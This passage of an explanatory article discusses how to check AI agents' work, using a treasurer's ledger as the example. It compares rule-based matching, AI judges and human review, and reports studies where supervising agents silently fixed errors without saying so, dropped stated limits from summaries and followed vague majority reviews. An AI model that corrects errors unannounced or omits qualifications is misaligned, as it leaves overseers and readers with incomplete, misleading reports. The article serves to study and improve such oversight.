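4. Report any payment that has no exact partner.

This check finds missing, duplicated, invented and altered payments, and even two payments whose recipients the model has swapped. But it can't find a payment filed under the wrong category, such as a dinner under travel, because the payment itself is unchanged.

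The check has to fit the request. One accounting task in DELEGATE-52 is to convert the amounts to euros, which changes every payment, so the program would have to convert each original amount itself and compare the results. Someone has to write and test these rules, but the treasurer can reuse them every month.

The parsers in DELEGATE-52 work on the same principle. Laban and colleagues compared them with simpler methods on 9,851 returned documents, scoring each method by how closely its ranking of the documents matched the parsers' ranking (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relationship). GPT 5.4, acting as a judge, scored 0.63 overall and 0.47 on the harder cases, where the returned document was within 20% of the original's length. Simple measures of overlapping text scored about 0.40 on those cases, so a leading model was only slightly better than comparing text without regard to meaning.

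This comparison used the parsers as the standard, and they are imperfect too. A low correlation also doesn't measure how often the judge missed serious damage, since the judge could have lowered it partly by ranking lightly damaged documents in the wrong order. But the judge tends to overrate damaged documents, which is dangerous for someone using its ratings to decide whether to forward a file.

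The researchers rejected GPT 5.4 as a judge partly because it cost $4 to $5 per 1,000 judgments. That is expensive for a large experiment, but a treasurer checking one ledger a month would pay very little. She could use a model as an extra check, as long as she didn't treat its approval as proof that the ledger was correct.

### Where AI judges work and where they fail

Auto mode's 89% and GPT 5.4's 0.47 come from different tasks. Auto mode had to recognise a clearly dangerous command, while GPT 5.4 had to compare two documents several pages long and rate all the differences between them. A second model is probably more reliable when it is given a narrow question and everything it needs to answer it.

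Two AI judges agreed only weakly when applying vaguer criteria in *RubricAtlas* (2026), a test of agents that write research reports. The judges applied ten general rules about flaws in arguments to the same 9,196 questions. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.16 for the median rule and 0.29 for the best one, which concerned calculations. For a typical rule, both judges flagged only about a tenth of the questions that either one flagged. The rules used words like "overstated" without defining how much exaggeration was too much. Checking whether a report's total matches the ledger leaves a judge much less room for interpretation.

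AI checkers can also raise false alarms. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on multi-stage data analysis, included an automated check for invented results. The check raised 34 flags, all of them wrong, and the researchers left it out of their findings. The paper also found that agents could calculate the right values and still take the wrong next step, so checking only the numbers would have missed the mistake.

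False alarms are a particular problem when errors are rare. Suppose three of the treasurer's 300 payments are in the wrong category, and a second model catches 90% of such errors but also flags 5% of correct payments. It would flag about 18 payments, and only two or three would be real errors. She might start dismissing the flags without reading them. But reading 18 payments is much easier than reading 300, so the model is useful if she keeps checking the payments it flags.

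### Agents that supervise other agents

In some products, a lead agent divides a job among several others and combines their reports into one answer. The user may assume that the lead agent has checked the others' work. *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption with RI-Bench, a set of simulations in which eight models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, took the senior role in three kinds of institution.

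In one study, agents acted as judges in real US Supreme Court cases. The researchers planted a false statement about the case's history in one side's arguments but left the official record correct. Only 2.9% of 3,832 rulings repeated the false statement as fact. The true figure may be lower, because human readers confirmed only five of the 15 examples they checked. This is good evidence that agents can avoid an error when the correct answer is available, although the models may have already learned about some of these famous cases in training.

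However, only 9% of the rulings openly corrected the error, or 25% when the instructions listed a judge's duties. The treasurer could have the same problem if a lead agent noticed a wrong total in the travel file and used the right one in its summary without saying so, leaving the file uncorrected.

Agents did worse when they had to weigh opinions. In simulations of peer review at an AI conference, they read one of 118 papers, the authors' reply and four reviews. Three vague reviews argued against the conference's real decision, and one detailed review supported it. The agents followed the vague majority in 48% of cases, with rates from 20% for Opus 5 to 71% for GLM-5.3, a Chinese model.

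Some of these agents would have reached the same decision without the vague reviews. Agents that saw only the paper disagreed with the real decision 31% of the time, though the real decision was not necessarily right. The vague majority therefore accounts for about 17 percentage points of the disagreement on average. The effect was zero for Opus 5 and 47 points for GLM-5.3.

A second layer of supervision changed almost nothing. One agent made a recommendation, and another, with access to the same papers and reviews, made the final decision, which matched the recommendation in 933 of 944 cases. An extra reviewer who starts from the previous reviewer's conclusion may add very little.

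Agents also dropped important qualifications. They wrote reports for British parliamentary committees using evidence that included claims from two witnesses, each with two stated limits, such as a small sample or provisional data. When agents cited one of these claims, they left out both limits 47% of the time. The exact rate is doubtful, because three people who labelled the same sample put it between 14% and 85%, but the failure is easy to recognise. If one agent reports that "travel spending fell by 10%, not counting December's invoices", the board may read only that it fell by 10%.

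Listing the duties of the role in the instructions helped considerably. Agents given the list followed the vague majority in 28% of cases instead of 48%, and dropped both limits in 33% of claims instead of 47%. The list had a modest drawback, because agents also agreed less often with a well-argued majority that matched the real decision (91% of the time instead of 99%). Choosing a generally stronger model was less dependable. GLM-5.3 ranked third of the eight models on a general index of ability, but last on the combined RI-Bench score when agents weren't given the list of duties.

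### Combining checks

Two checks work best together when they miss different errors. Suppose that a year's ledgers contain 100 errors: 70 payments that the model miscopied or lost and 30 that it put in the wrong category. The matching program finds all 70 of the first kind and none of the second. A second model finds 60% of each. These numbers are invented, but they show how much the choice of combination matters:

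| Checks used | Errors left |
|---|---|
| One model | 40 |
| Two models that miss the same errors | 40 |
| Two models whose mistakes are unrelated | 16 |
| Matching program | 30 |
| Matching program and one model | 12 |
| Matching program, one model and a person who finds half of the remaining errors | 6 |

The auditor in Alibaba's harness starts with a fresh prompt, which should make it less likely to repeat the mistakes of the agent that did the work. Using a model from a different company may also help, but the two models may still miss the same errors.

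No single check is good at everything:

| Error | Program with fixed rules | Second model | Person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing or altered payment | Finds it if the rules allow for the requested changes | Finds some, but may overrate a damaged document | Easily misses it in a long file |
| Wrong category | Finds it only if the correct category is on record | May find it, given clear rules and the receipt | Well placed to find it if she knows the payment |
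| Limit missing from a summary | Finds it only if someone has listed the limits | Often misses it, but does better with explicit instructions | Finds it by reading the source |
| Amount invented for an unreadable receipt | Finds it only if another record has the true amount | May find it if it can read the receipt | Can find it by opening the receipt |
| Destructive command | Blocks what the rules cover | Caught 89% in Anthropic's experiment | Caught 14%, and fewer in long sessions |

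The treasurer's best first step is to run the matching program, because it takes little effort and its results are nearly certain. A second model can then compare each category with her written rules and the receipts. She can spend her own time on the payments the model flags, the largest amounts and a random sample of the rest, which is her only way to learn what the software misses.

She can also measure her own detection rate with a small version of Anthropic's experiment. A colleague could plant 20 errors in copies of old ledgers, keep a list of them and have her review the copies as usual. If she found eight, her detection rate would be about 40%, though the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 19 to 64%. Even this rough estimate would be a better basis for deciding when to review than the 80% in the earlier examples.
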